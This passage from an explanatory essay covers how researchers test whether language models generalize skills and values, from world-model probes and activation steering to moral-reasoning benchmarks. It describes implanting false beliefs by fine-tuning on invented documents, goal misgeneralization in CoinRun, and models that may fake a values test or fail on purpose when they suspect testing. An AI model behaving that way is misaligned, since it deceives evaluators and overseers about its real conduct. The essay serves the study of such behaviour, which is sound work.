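- distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

A network that always gave the same prediction would score perfectly on respecting state and zero on distinguishing it, so both measures are needed.

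The orbit network did badly on this test. Across 100 small tasks, it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. The researchers also trained it to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, using 1 percent of the true values, and it predicted the rest poorly.

In a larger experiment, they used a program to search for a formula that matched the network's force predictions. Newton's law says that force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one in which force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions every time.

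A search of this kind returns some formula even when the predictions follow no simple law, so these five strange formulas don't mean that the network had learned five strange laws. The comparison with the oracle is also uneven because the oracle received each planet's mass. The network couldn't work out the mass from the positions, since a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit. To compensate, the researchers included two force values from each test system in the training data. The network still failed in the experiment on our own solar system, which is cleaner because the researchers removed the effect of the masses by rescaling the forces within each orbit.

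In a small test, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also made mostly poor predictions. Each model was given the positions of a planet and ten values of the force, and had to fill in the rest without being told that the values were forces. These models can state Newton's law, so they may have had trouble recognizing that it applied.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the original experiment made the law of gravity unnecessarily hard to learn. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token, so the network started training with no information about which bins were close together in space. Even after training, it represented positions only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not calculate gravity. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the coordinates and added noise during training to make the network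 less sensitive to its own small errors. When given a long history of positions, the network learned to fit ellipses, much as Kepler did. When limited to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newton's forces.

This is the tokenization objection again, with better evidence than the rewritten puzzles gave. It also suggests why good prediction is not enough. A network that can see a long stretch of an orbit can predict the rest by continuing the curve, so it doesn't need to learn about forces. But a network that does represent force may still not use that representation on a new task, and Vafa and colleagues measured whether it does.

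They also tested networks trained on the moves of Othello, a game in which players place black and white tiles on a board. The networks almost always predicted legal moves, but had mediocre scores for respecting and distinguishing the state of the board. When one network had to reconstruct the board, it often got tiles wrong but the set of legal moves right. It had apparently learned as much about the board as it needed to predict legal moves.

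It isn't clear that a low score matters in practice. The researchers combined the two scores into a ratio, found that it correlated strongly with accuracy on new Othello tasks, and concluded that networks with a better inductive bias adapt better. However, they didn't report whether the correlations were positive or negative. The published scores give a correlation of −0.96 for a task about the edge squares, so networks with higher ratios did worse. Most of this correlation comes from one untrained network with an extreme ratio.

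A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained on Othello moves judged which colour had more tiles with 95.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75.4 percent for an untrained one. Training had taught the network something useful about the board, but the probe did not detect it. On the probe's measures, the untrained network scored about the same as the trained one for respecting state (0.71 against 0.70) and much higher for distinguishing state (0.84 against 0.62).

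### Finding recall and reasoning inside a network

At each layer of a language model, the model represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the activations for questions that require reasoning, such as (5 + 2) × 3, and for questions that require memory, such as the capital of the USA. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a direction, *r*, that points from typical memory activations towards typical reasoning ones. The researchers could then change a model's activations, *h*, as it worked:

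- to push along the direction: *h*′ = *h* + α*r*
- to remove the direction: *h*′ = *h* − (*r̂* · *h*)*r̂*

Here α sets the strength of the push and *r̂* is *r* scaled to length 1. A negative α pushes the model towards memory.

They tried this on four small models. A broad exam included questions that GPT-4o had classified as reasoning questions. On these, a push towards reasoning raised accuracy from 24.2 to 33.5 percent for LLaMA3-8B and from 29.2 to 44.7 percent for Gemma2-9B, but by less than a percentage point for Mistral-7B. On the exam's memory questions, a push the other way raised LLaMA3-8B's accuracy from 41.1 to 48.3 percent.

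When Hong and colleagues pushed models away from reasoning, accuracy fell more on *GSM-Symbolic*, which contains variants of GSM8K questions, than on GSM8K itself. A very weak push even improved accuracy on GSM8K slightly. They suspect that the models had seen GSM8K in training and could answer partly from memory. This would support Mirzadeh and colleagues' interpretation of the gap between the two tests. But the variants also contain larger numbers, so anything that impairs calculation should reduce accuracy on them more, whether or not the models had memorized the originals.

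The direction may also reflect topic more than reasoning. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, found that a single direction in a small Qwen model separated 400 mathematics and trivia questions, matched for length, with 99.75 percent accuracy. But a simple classifier that used only the words in each question reached 96 percent. In a version of the model trained further with reinforcement learning, one direction still separated the questions almost perfectly, but it differed greatly from the original. The average cosine similarity between the old and new directions was 0.45, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. A direction found in one version of a model may therefore be unreliable in the next.

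Pushing a model's activations along a direction gives stronger evidence than just finding the direction, because it shows that the direction affects the answers. It still doesn't show that the direction represents reasoning. For instance, moving activations towards those typical of mathematics problems might only make a model more likely to write out its steps.

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, looked for separate components instead of a direction. They gave a model 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions and identified the parts that responded differently to the two sets. They then disabled those parts by replacing their activations or setting them to zero. The table shows the change in accuracy:

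| Parts disabled | Recall questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Recall parts | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning parts | −3% | −14% |
| Random parts, same number | −2% | −2% |

The random control shows that general damage didn't cause the larger losses. Disabling each set of parts also hurt performance on a different kind of question, so the result can't be explained by one kind being easier to disrupt. This is reasonable evidence that, in this model, some parts contribute more to answering one kind of question and some to the other.

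It is much weaker evidence that those parts carry out recall and reasoning, because the two sets of questions differ in other ways. Many of the reasoning questions were linguistics puzzles in languages such as Chickasaw, so a part that helps the model read unfamiliar words would look like a reasoning part. Another sample question states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in, which a model could answer from memory. Disabling parts can also give misleading results. The model may fail because it received activations unlike any it normally produces, or succeed because other parts took over.

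The study by Fartale and colleagues is also small, and its write-up is inconsistent. It used 30 questions of each kind, so a 15 percent loss is about four or five questions. The abstract mentions three families of models, but the described experiments used only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the conclusion leaves the other families for future work. The researchers also write that early layers support recall and later layers support reasoning, but two of the three layers they list as specialized for reasoning are near the start.

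A more useful experiment would disable the parts of a model thought to handle recall while it adds the same digits in base 10 and base 9. A sum such as 27 + 35 carries once in either base, so the wording and most of the steps would be the same. If only the base-10 answers got worse, that would be good evidence that the model had been recalling them.

### Teaching a model a false fact

When researchers are unsure what a model saw in training, they can teach it something new. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught models false claims, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and tested whether the models used the claims or only repeated them.

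Researchers compared three ways to teach a model a claim. The simplest was to state it in the prompt. The second, mechanistic editing, changed selected values inside the model to replace one association with another. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning, trained the model on tens of thousands of invented documents, such as articles and textbook passages, written as if the claim were true. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and covered 24 claims of varying plausibility.

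For the cake claim, the less direct tests included:

- writing the code for a smart oven
- describing temperature-related safety rules for a commercial bakery
- estimating a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance, which depends on how hot its ovens run

Models usually used a claim in all these settings, whether they had learned it from documents or had it in their prompts. Mechanistic editing mostly failed. It could implant one consequence of a claim but didn't produce a consistent set of beliefs.

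The tests may be closer to the training material than they look. The invented documents drew on a long description of the false world that included implications of the claim, so some of them may well have discussed oven wear. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents spread a claim much better than paraphrases of the same description. That could be because the model learns the claim more deeply from varied documents, or because those documents cover more of the situations in the test.

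The researchers then challenged the models by warning them that their training had included something false, asking them to find the error in a text that repeated the claim, or having another model argue against them for four turns. The models often abandoned claims from the prompt but kept most claims from documents. Extra reasoning made little difference in a separate test with Qwen3 32B. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes combining the two methods by training a model on documents while the claim is in its prompt. This worked better than prompting alone, but the models still abandoned the claims when challenged repeatedly.

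Dropping a claim under challenge isn't always a sign of poor understanding. If a model reads a false statement in its prompt and is then told to rely on what it believes, it should probably reject the statement. Similarly, a model working in base 9 should follow the unusual rule for as long as the task requires and then go back to ordinary arithmetic.

The results were most revealing for the least plausible claims, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. After training on documents that presented this law as true, a model used it to solve physics problems and to adjust its estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it to criticize a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. Testing the model only on applying the law or only on criticizing it would have given the wrong impression.

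The evidence from the activations was also mixed. The team trained a classifier to tell true statements from false ones by a model's activations, and it labelled most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. A stricter classifier, trained on a smaller model to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, still picked out most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible. The model may nevertheless have believed the ones that were picked out, because the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the classifier may have detected that difference. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues more broadly that it is as hard to establish whether a model holds an implanted belief as whether it holds any other, since the model may be playing a role or responding to the context.

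Slocum and colleagues also implanted only isolated factual claims. They did not test whether values or larger systems of belief spread to new situations in the same way.

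## What a pass or a failure licenses

Even after a tester has matched the two versions of a task, added a comprehension check and ruled out the measurement faults described earlier, the result is only a pair of scores. A tester who infers from them that the model understands addition, or that it doesn't, could be wrong in either case. The inference is harder when the concept is a value such as honesty, because people then want to know what the model will do as well as what it can do.

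### When a failure is not a missing concept

The argument from failure is that if a model does badly without the usual cues, its earlier success must have depended on them, so it doesn't hold the concept in a general form.

Failing a test shows that a model can't extend a concept only if nothing else stopped it from showing what it knows. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of babies, who drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But babies stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. They seem to expect unsupported objects to fall, and may drop toys only because they can't control their hands well.

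Removing an obstacle can also confirm that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees can't speak English, but that could be due to the shape of their vocal tracts. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which is much better evidence that he lacked the competence than his inability to speak.

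Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each. For instance, image classifiers gave seemingly bizarre answers, such as labelling a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", when they had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose in the same way, people agreed with the classifiers more often than chance would predict. Similarly, if a model has to answer base-9 sums immediately, the people it is compared with should do them in their heads.

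In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define a model's competence as its capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. They argue that researchers readily doubt a model's successes but rarely doubt its failures, and they describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide competence.

A model may fail a test because the test makes an extra demand that has nothing to do with the concept. For example, a tester might ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English, and require the answer 1 or 2. Hu and Frank found that models often did better when researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model can't answer a question about someone's false belief in the required format but may still give the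 right completion a higher probability.

Another obstacle is too little computation, as when a model has to answer at once but would succeed if it could write out its steps. The last obstacle is interference from another process. Nanda and colleagues trained small networks on modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. They found that a network could already contain a general procedure while memorized answers still caused errors on new sums.

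Interference from memorized answers matters most for tests that change a rule. A model that writes 89 for 27 + 62 in base 9 may still have a procedure for carrying at nine that a memorized base-10 sum overrode.

This defence risks excusing any failure, since one can always suggest another obstacle. A useful excuse specifies the obstacle and predicts that the failure will disappear without it. Millière and Rathkopf find the counting explanation for failures with shuffled alphabets plausible, and Lewis and Mitchell could test it because the obstacle was specific.

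Firestone also describes a failure that holds up under this kind of scrutiny. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same. All nine scored at or near chance, although people find the task trivial. The networks easily learned to judge whether two objects were touching. People and networks had the same two answers to choose from, and human limitations can't explain why people did better. These networks are much older and simpler than current models, but the reasoning applies to any system.

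The human side of a comparison needs checking too. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. People may also get more help than the models. In one study of deeply nested sentences, people outperformed language models, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen gave models a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

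A well-controlled failure supports only the claim that this model doesn't reliably apply the concept in this setting, with this prompt, amount of time and set of tools. That may be all a user needs to know. For example, a pharmacist who wants a dose calculated isn't helped by a model that has the relevant competence but can't use it.

### When a pass fits more than one rule

A model's correct answers fit more than one rule, so they don't prove that it worked them out from the intended rule, even where recall would have given wrong answers. Kripke illustrates the problem with an invented operation, "quus", which matches addition unless either number is 57 or more, when it gives 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes someone who has never added a number that large and who answers 125 when asked for 68 + 57. A sceptic then suggests that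 this person has always meant quus by "plus" and should have answered 5. Larger sums would rule out this version of quus, but the sceptic could then propose another with a higher threshold.

A model that correctly adds every pair of two-digit base-9 numbers, 5,184 sums in all, could be carrying at nine in every sum, or at nine in two-digit sums and at ten in longer ones. Both rules give 100 for 27 + 62, but for 127 + 262 the first gives 400 and the second gives 389. Testing three-digit sums would expose the second rule, but not one that switches to ten at four digits.

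Kripke's sceptic grants that we might know everything about a person's past behaviour and mental states, and asks what in all of this makes it true that the person meant plus. A tester only needs to predict what a model will do next, so some replies that Kripke rejects are still useful. One is that plus is a simpler rule than quus. That may not settle what someone meant, but it is a good reason to expect the next answer to be 125. The sceptic's argument also applies to people, so it can't show that people follow rules and models don't.

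Another reply is that someone who means plus is disposed to give sums as answers, but people can also be disposed to make mistakes. As noted earlier, several 2025 models often went wrong when adding long numbers. Judged only by its answers, such a model computes a function that matches addition for short numbers and differs from it for some long ones. Calling the wrong answers slips assumes that the model is following addition, which the test was meant to establish. The distinction between competence and performance therefore can't settle the matter without independent evidence, such as errors that are scattered at random or that disappear when the model checks its work.

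A tester can concentrate on the rival rules that training might plausibly have produced. Nobody trains a model on quus, but most sums in ordinary text are short, so a model may well have learned a method that works only on short numbers. Tests with longer numbers, other bases, number words or subtractions that undo the sum can each rule out several such methods that another thousand two-digit sums would leave in place. More than one rule will always fit the results, but these tests leave fewer plausible ones.

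Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, show that models with similar scores on word problems can differ when they have to write a general formula and apply it. In one example, Janet collects 16 eggs, eats 3, uses 4 for baking and sells the rest for $2 each. The model first had to write a general formula, (*a* − *b* − *c*) × *d*, and then use its own formula to solve a matching problem about a laboratory that makes ceramic blanks. Two Qwen3 models of different sizes solved 91.6 and 90.2 percent of the matching problems directly. When they had to use their formulas, the larger model solved 86.9 percent and the smaller one 72.0 percent.

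The researchers also tried to check which rule a model was using by asking for its steps. They gave the model a procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and had it record its progress after each digit. With five-digit numbers, the larger Qwen3 model got 90 of 100 sums right, but only 24 of those came with a correct record. Barman and colleagues conclude that a correct sum doesn't show that the model applied the rule.

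That is true of the rule they supplied, but the model may have used another sound method of addition or made a mistake in the record. Millière and Rathkopf warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a method must resemble the human one to be genuine. On their view, an unfamiliar procedure that works for every sum would count as competence, but a lookup table of sums would not. In this experiment, accuracy fell to 39 percent with 35-digit numbers, so whatever method the model used was unreliable at that length.

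### How the model got the skill

A pass also doesn't show how much preparation the model needed. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the paper that introduced ARC, Chollet (2019) argues that developers can give a system almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this definition, a system rates higher when it reaches a given level of skill with less prior knowledge and experience, and when it handles tasks that differ more from those it has seen before.

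Two models might both score 90 percent on base-9 sums, one after 20 worked examples and the other after a million exercises. They are equally skilled in base 9, but the first model's score is better evidence that it can extend the idea of place value, and that model would be more likely to do well in base 11.

Chollet also asks whether a task is new to the developers as well as to the model. Suppose developers hear about a base-9 test and add thousands of base-9 exercises to the training data. They have then done some of the adapting themselves, even if the model has never seen the exact sums on the test. Keeping the test questions secret does not prevent this if developers know what kind of questions to expect. Chollet therefore counts the developers as part of the system and proposes using tasks that are new to both them and the model.

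Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model trained on, so they can't calculate its efficiency in this sense. The measured efficiency also depends on the choice of tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Chollet accepts that skill rather than efficiency is the right measure when the task itself is the goal. For example, a company that only needs base-9 sums has no reason to care how many exercises the model trained on.

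### Tools as part of the system

Millière and Rathkopf compare a model with limited computation to a student who fails a problem in their head but solves it with pen and paper. Most people would give the student credit for the second attempt. Letting a model run code may likewise just remove an obstacle. But if the student used a calculator with a base-9 setting, the calculator would do the whole sum, and the student would deserve little of the credit.

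When a model uses a tool, it helps to say whether a claim is about the model alone or the model with the tool, and to ask what the tool left for the model to do. In Python, `int("27", 9)` gives 25 and `int("62", 9)` gives 56. Python can add these to get 81, but it has no built-in command for writing 81 in base 9, so the model has to supply that step. A model that gets to 100 this way has shown that it knows what base-9 numerals mean, but not that it can carry at nine in column addition. The result supports a claim about the model with Python and a weaker one about the model alone.

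By this standard, the agents that designed their own Brainfuck generators deserve much of the credit for their programs, more than those that received a ready-made library.

### Extending a value

The sum 27 + 62 in base 9 is 100 regardless of anyone's opinion, but questions about values rarely have answers of this kind. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, uses the term "concept extrapolation" for taking a concept or goal defined in a narrow setting and extending it safely to a more general one.

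*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong helped write, uses the definition of death to illustrate the problem. People once defined death as the heart stopping, which worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain always occurred together. Modern surgery made it possible to stop a heart without the other two, so a police AI with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Franklin and colleagues say that the features of any concept can separate in this way unless the concept has a mathematical definition. That would explain why base 9 makes such a clean test, and why nobody can write a similar answer key for honesty.

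In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong says that some concepts have one natural extension and others have several. "Temperature" now refers both to a physical quantity and to how warm something feels. A moral idea can also grow well beyond what its writers meant, as when "all men are created equal" eventually led to votes for women. Armstrong doesn't believe that human values have a true essence for an AI to discover. He proposes that the AI generate several candidate extensions, then either ask people to choose or act cautiously to do reasonably well on all of them.

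The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised a problem much like quus. Someone who wants a high bank balance might want it to be high only until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and low after that. Armstrong replied that we should ignore such sudden reversals unless the person's behaviour points to one. This is reasonable, but it rules out only far-fetched accounts of what the person wants.

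Sensible people can still disagree about whether a concept applies to a new case. Suppose a model summarizes a project for a colleague and leaves out a run that failed because someone forgot to plug in the equipment. One reader may call this misleading and another may call it good editing. Other cases are clear, such as hiding a failed trial to make a drug look effective, and a tester can mark the model's answers to those right or wrong. For disputed cases, the tester can only report how closely the model's answers agree with those of certain people or with a written standard such as a model spec.

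### The coin at the end of the level

A system may have the skill to extend a concept in the way everyone agrees is right and still do something else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent, a neural network, controls a character that starts at the left of each level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent was rewarded only for reaching it.

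The coin was at the right end of every training level, so the agent got the same reward whether it learned to get the coin or to go right. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent remains capable in the new setting but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. An agent that kept running into enemies would also miss the coin, but because it lacked skill, and counting coins alone wouldn't show which kind of failure had occurred.

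A count of successes can make an agent appear to have the right goal when it doesn't. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels of *CoinRun* with the coin in random positions, and it got the coin in 59.13 percent of them. But a crude program that always moved right, sometimes jumping, got the coin in 55.50 percent by running into it. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

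Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In both cases, the agent had trained on some levels where getting the coin was different from reaching the end.

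Armstrong and colleagues tried to fix the problem without giving the agent any reward in the new levels. Their method produced two candidate goals, and a person could pick the right one by comparing two images. The resulting agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels. But unlike the standard agent, it had also trained on levels with moved coins, so the improvement may not come entirely from the right goal. The algorithm belongs to Aligned AI, which makes the result harder for others to check.

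It is also hard to tell exactly which goal an agent has learned. Langosco and colleagues point out that the CoinRun agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end, although further tests favoured "go to the right". In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time, excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, and nothing in the training specified which.

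### Three claims about a value

Nobody could ask the CoinRun agent what it was supposed to do. A language model can be asked, but it may describe its intended goal perfectly and still act differently. Con artists, similarly, understand honesty well enough to know what their victims will believe, but honesty doesn't guide what they do. So saying that a model "has" a value could mean any of three things, illustrated here with honesty about failed experiments.

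| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the value | It explains why a report should mention failed experiments | Whether it can recognize a misleading report of an unfamiliar kind |
| It applies the value in new cases | When asked to judge such a report, it spots the misleading omission | Whether it would leave out the same result in its own report |
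| It acts on the value in new cases | When asked only for a persuasive report, it includes the failed experiment | Whether it would do so under more pressure or in other kinds of work |

The claims need separate tests because a later one can be true of a system when an earlier one is not. A CoinRun agent with varied training goes to the coin but can't explain why. A language model might report failed experiments out of habit but explain the reason poorly.

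Knowing a value and applying it on request are skills, so testing them raises the same problems as testing base-9 sums. Acting on a value is a tendency, which takes more care to test. The task shouldn't mention honesty, and it should include a reason to be dishonest, such as a user who hopes for good news. The tester also has to check that the model noticed the failed experiment, because otherwise leaving it out shows a lack of skill, as running into an enemy does in CoinRun. If honest answers usually pleased people during training, a test in which honesty also pleases the user is like a CoinRun level with the coin at the end. The model would pass whether it had learned to be honest or to please people.

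A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. This is less of a problem when a model passes a test of skill. A model that can't add in base 9 won't get the sums right just because it suspects a test, though one that can might fail on purpose. A pass on a test of values is easy to fake, because a model that recognizes the test and what the testers hope to see can behave well there and differently elsewhere. Testers can make the task resemble real work, or run it twice, with one prompt calling it a test and the other calling it real. A difference in behavior would show that suspicion matters. Finding no difference would be less informative, because the model may not believe either prompt.

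## Applying moral concepts to unfamiliar cases

To test whether a model can apply a value in new cases, a tester needs cases that nobody has already settled for it. These are harder to find than new sums. Philosophers have published their best dilemmas together with decades of commentary, so a model that gives a thoughtful answer to a famous one may be repeating what it read. (Whether the model would act on its answer is a separate question, as the previous section explained.)

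### Cases that look like something else

In February 2026, *Nature* published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, by Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a publication of one co-author's university, the paper's central distinction is between moral performance, which means giving morally appropriate answers, and moral competence, which means giving them because of morally relevant considerations. A model could perform well just by imitating the moral reasoning in its training data. The researchers call this the facsimile problem.

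They recommend adversarial cases, which are new to the model and which it will do badly on if it guesses what the tester wants to hear. In one of their examples, artificial insemination would make a man both the father and the half-brother of the same child. *Moral evaluations*, a set of slides by Moore and Gottlieb for a Stanford course, gives two versions of a similar case, in which a man whose son is infertile agrees to help the son and his wife have a child. In one version, the man insists on having sex with his son's wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic, and everyone involved knows and consents.

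The family relationships are the same in both versions, so a model that reacts to the resemblance to incest may condemn both. A model that considers deceit and consent should treat them differently. But the versions differ in several ways, so a change of verdict wouldn't show which difference mattered. A third version, in which the father donates through a clinic but the husband never finds out, would help identify it.

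The paper also discusses "moral multidimensionality", meaning that what is right depends on many features of the context. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when planning a surprise party, and whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. The paper therefore suggests giving models many versions of each case, some with relevant changes and some with irrelevant ones. The format should vary too, because researchers have found models giving opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

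Moral norms differ between cultures, and no choice of cases removes this problem of pluralism. Some communities would object to the father's donation even if it took place at a clinic with everyone's consent. The authors suggest that developing tests for particular cultures may require a global effort. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, doesn't believe that current AI systems have moral competence, but he says the tests needed to establish it don't exist yet.

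### Picking out what matters

Before anyone can weigh the considerations in a case, they have to notice them. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, argue that most tests skip this step because the writer of a dilemma has already picked out the considerations. The writer leaves out the background, uses words such as "steal" or "lie" that hint at a verdict, and ends with an explicit choice. In one published dilemma, a technology reviewer finds a product poor and possibly harmful, and must either criticize it in public or stay silent to keep the company's goodwill. The dilemma contains no irrelevant details for a model to filter out.

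Their first experiment used 12 published dilemmas. Six models and 22 members of the public had to do five things:

- identify the morally relevant features
- say how important each one was
- explain why it mattered
- reach an overall judgement
- name any further information they would want

Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers and picked the better one for each task. The second experiment used 12 new cases based on unpublished stories, with morally loaded words removed and irrelevant details included. The researchers also collected answers from professional philosophers and recruited 586 new judges.

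The researchers used the judges' choices to estimate a strength β for each source of answers, with the public's strength fixed at zero. The estimated chance that a judge prefers a model's answer to one from the public is 1 / (1 + e^(−β)). The table gives this chance, in percent, for the first task. A dash means the model did not differ significantly from the public.

| Model | Published dilemmas | New cases with irrelevant details |
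|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | – |
| o1 | 56 | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54 | 47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53 | 41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45 |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

On the new cases, Claude and Gemini were also worse than the public at judging how important each feature was. No model differed significantly from the public in explaining why features mattered or in reaching a conclusion. Kilov and colleagues conclude that ready-made dilemmas may make models look substantially better at moral reasoning than they are.

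The experiments support this only in part. Unlike the old cases, the new ones were unpublished, but they also had different wording and extra details, and there was no plain version of them for comparison. Models may have done worse on them because they had to filter out noise, or because they had already read the old ones. The comparison with people was also uneven, because for each case the researchers chose the best of several human answers but used each model's first answer.

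The judges may not have been able to recognize good moral reasoning either. The philosophers' answers did no better than the public's on any of the five tasks. Ordinary people may be as good at this as specialists, or the judges may have been responding to style. *A moral Turing test* reports that features such as length, typos and first-person pronouns affected whether people agreed with a moral justification, and that people agreed less when they thought an AI had written it.

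A year later, several of the same researchers reached a more favourable conclusion about eight newer models, using a method that needs no judges. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) had a model write 1,000 short cases about matters such as fairness, loyalty and harm. They then added noise by putting an unrelated emotional story before the case, adding irrelevant details to it, or placing it in an unrelated chat. Each model listed the morally relevant features with and without the noise, and a program measured how similar the two lists were in meaning. The noise often changed the number of features listed, but the similarity between the lists stayed above the researchers' threshold in every condition.

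Unlike the 2025 experiments, this one compares each case with a noisy version of itself. The researchers kept only cases with at least as many moral words as non-moral ones, as scored by a standard dictionary, and preferred the clearest examples. Moral words are the cues that the earlier study had tried to remove. Current models may well ignore noise when the important facts are described in morally loaded language, but still miss a wrong described in neutral terms.

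Even when a model lists the right features, its verdict may not be stable. The emotional stories came from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), where such material shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 percent, even in cases with little ambiguity. The two experiments measured different things, so both results could be right. A model might identify the lie and the broken promise both times, but judge them more harshly after reading a sad story.

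### Grading the reasoning

Testers can grade a model's reasoning without judging its conclusion. *MOREBENCH* (2025) does this with 1,000 dilemmas in which more than one conclusion is defensible. An expert, usually a moral philosopher, wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning about each dilemma, and a second expert reviewed them. For example, a good answer to a case about AI chess tutors should recognize that relying on the tutor could stunt students' own thinking and hurt their tournament results as a consequence. GPT-5-mini made this connection and Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't.

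Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically harmful). An answer satisfies a positive criterion by including what it describes and a negative one by avoiding it. The score can be written as

score = 100 × (total size of the weights of satisfied criteria) / (total size of all weights)

Suppose an answer is graded on three criteria with weights +3, +2 and −3, and it meets the first, misses the second and avoids the third. It earns 3 points for the first and 3 for avoiding the third, out of a possible 8, so it scores 100 × (3 + 3) / 8 = 75. Another language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, because there are more than 23,000 criteria.

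The researchers mainly graded the reasoning that models write before they answer. Across 14 models, this reasoning satisfied 81.1 percent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9 percent of those about weighing considerations logically. The first figure probably makes the models look better than they are, because a blank page would satisfy every negative criterion. The differences between companies are also hard to interpret, because for many commercial models the researchers could see only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out points the model considered.

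Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that the experts and the models did different jobs. The experts listed everything a good answer might mention, while the models wrote an answer. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write lists of criteria too, the lists covered far more of what the experts had included. These are the percentages for four of the models on 100 dilemmas:

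| Model | Covered by its answer | Covered by its list of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 54.1 | 85.7 |

Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that even small models can identify most of the moral considerations in a case. But Mistral 7B is a small model from 2023, and it would be surprising if it understood these dilemmas almost as well as Claude Opus 4.6. A long list of general points, such as considering everyone affected and being honest about uncertainty, might match many of the experts' criteria on any dilemma. Researchers could test for this by grading each list against the criteria for a different dilemma. If coverage stayed high, the lists would be weak evidence of how well the model understood the case.

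They also argue that many of the experts' criteria were too narrow. The benchmark's instructions called for criteria that most good answers would meet. GPT-5.4 classified 44 percent of the criteria as falling short of this and rewrote them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked its work. The average score across 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Scores therefore depend heavily on how the criteria are worded, but broader criteria are also easier to meet. On the rewritten criteria, Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2, so the revised test barely separates weak models from strong ones.

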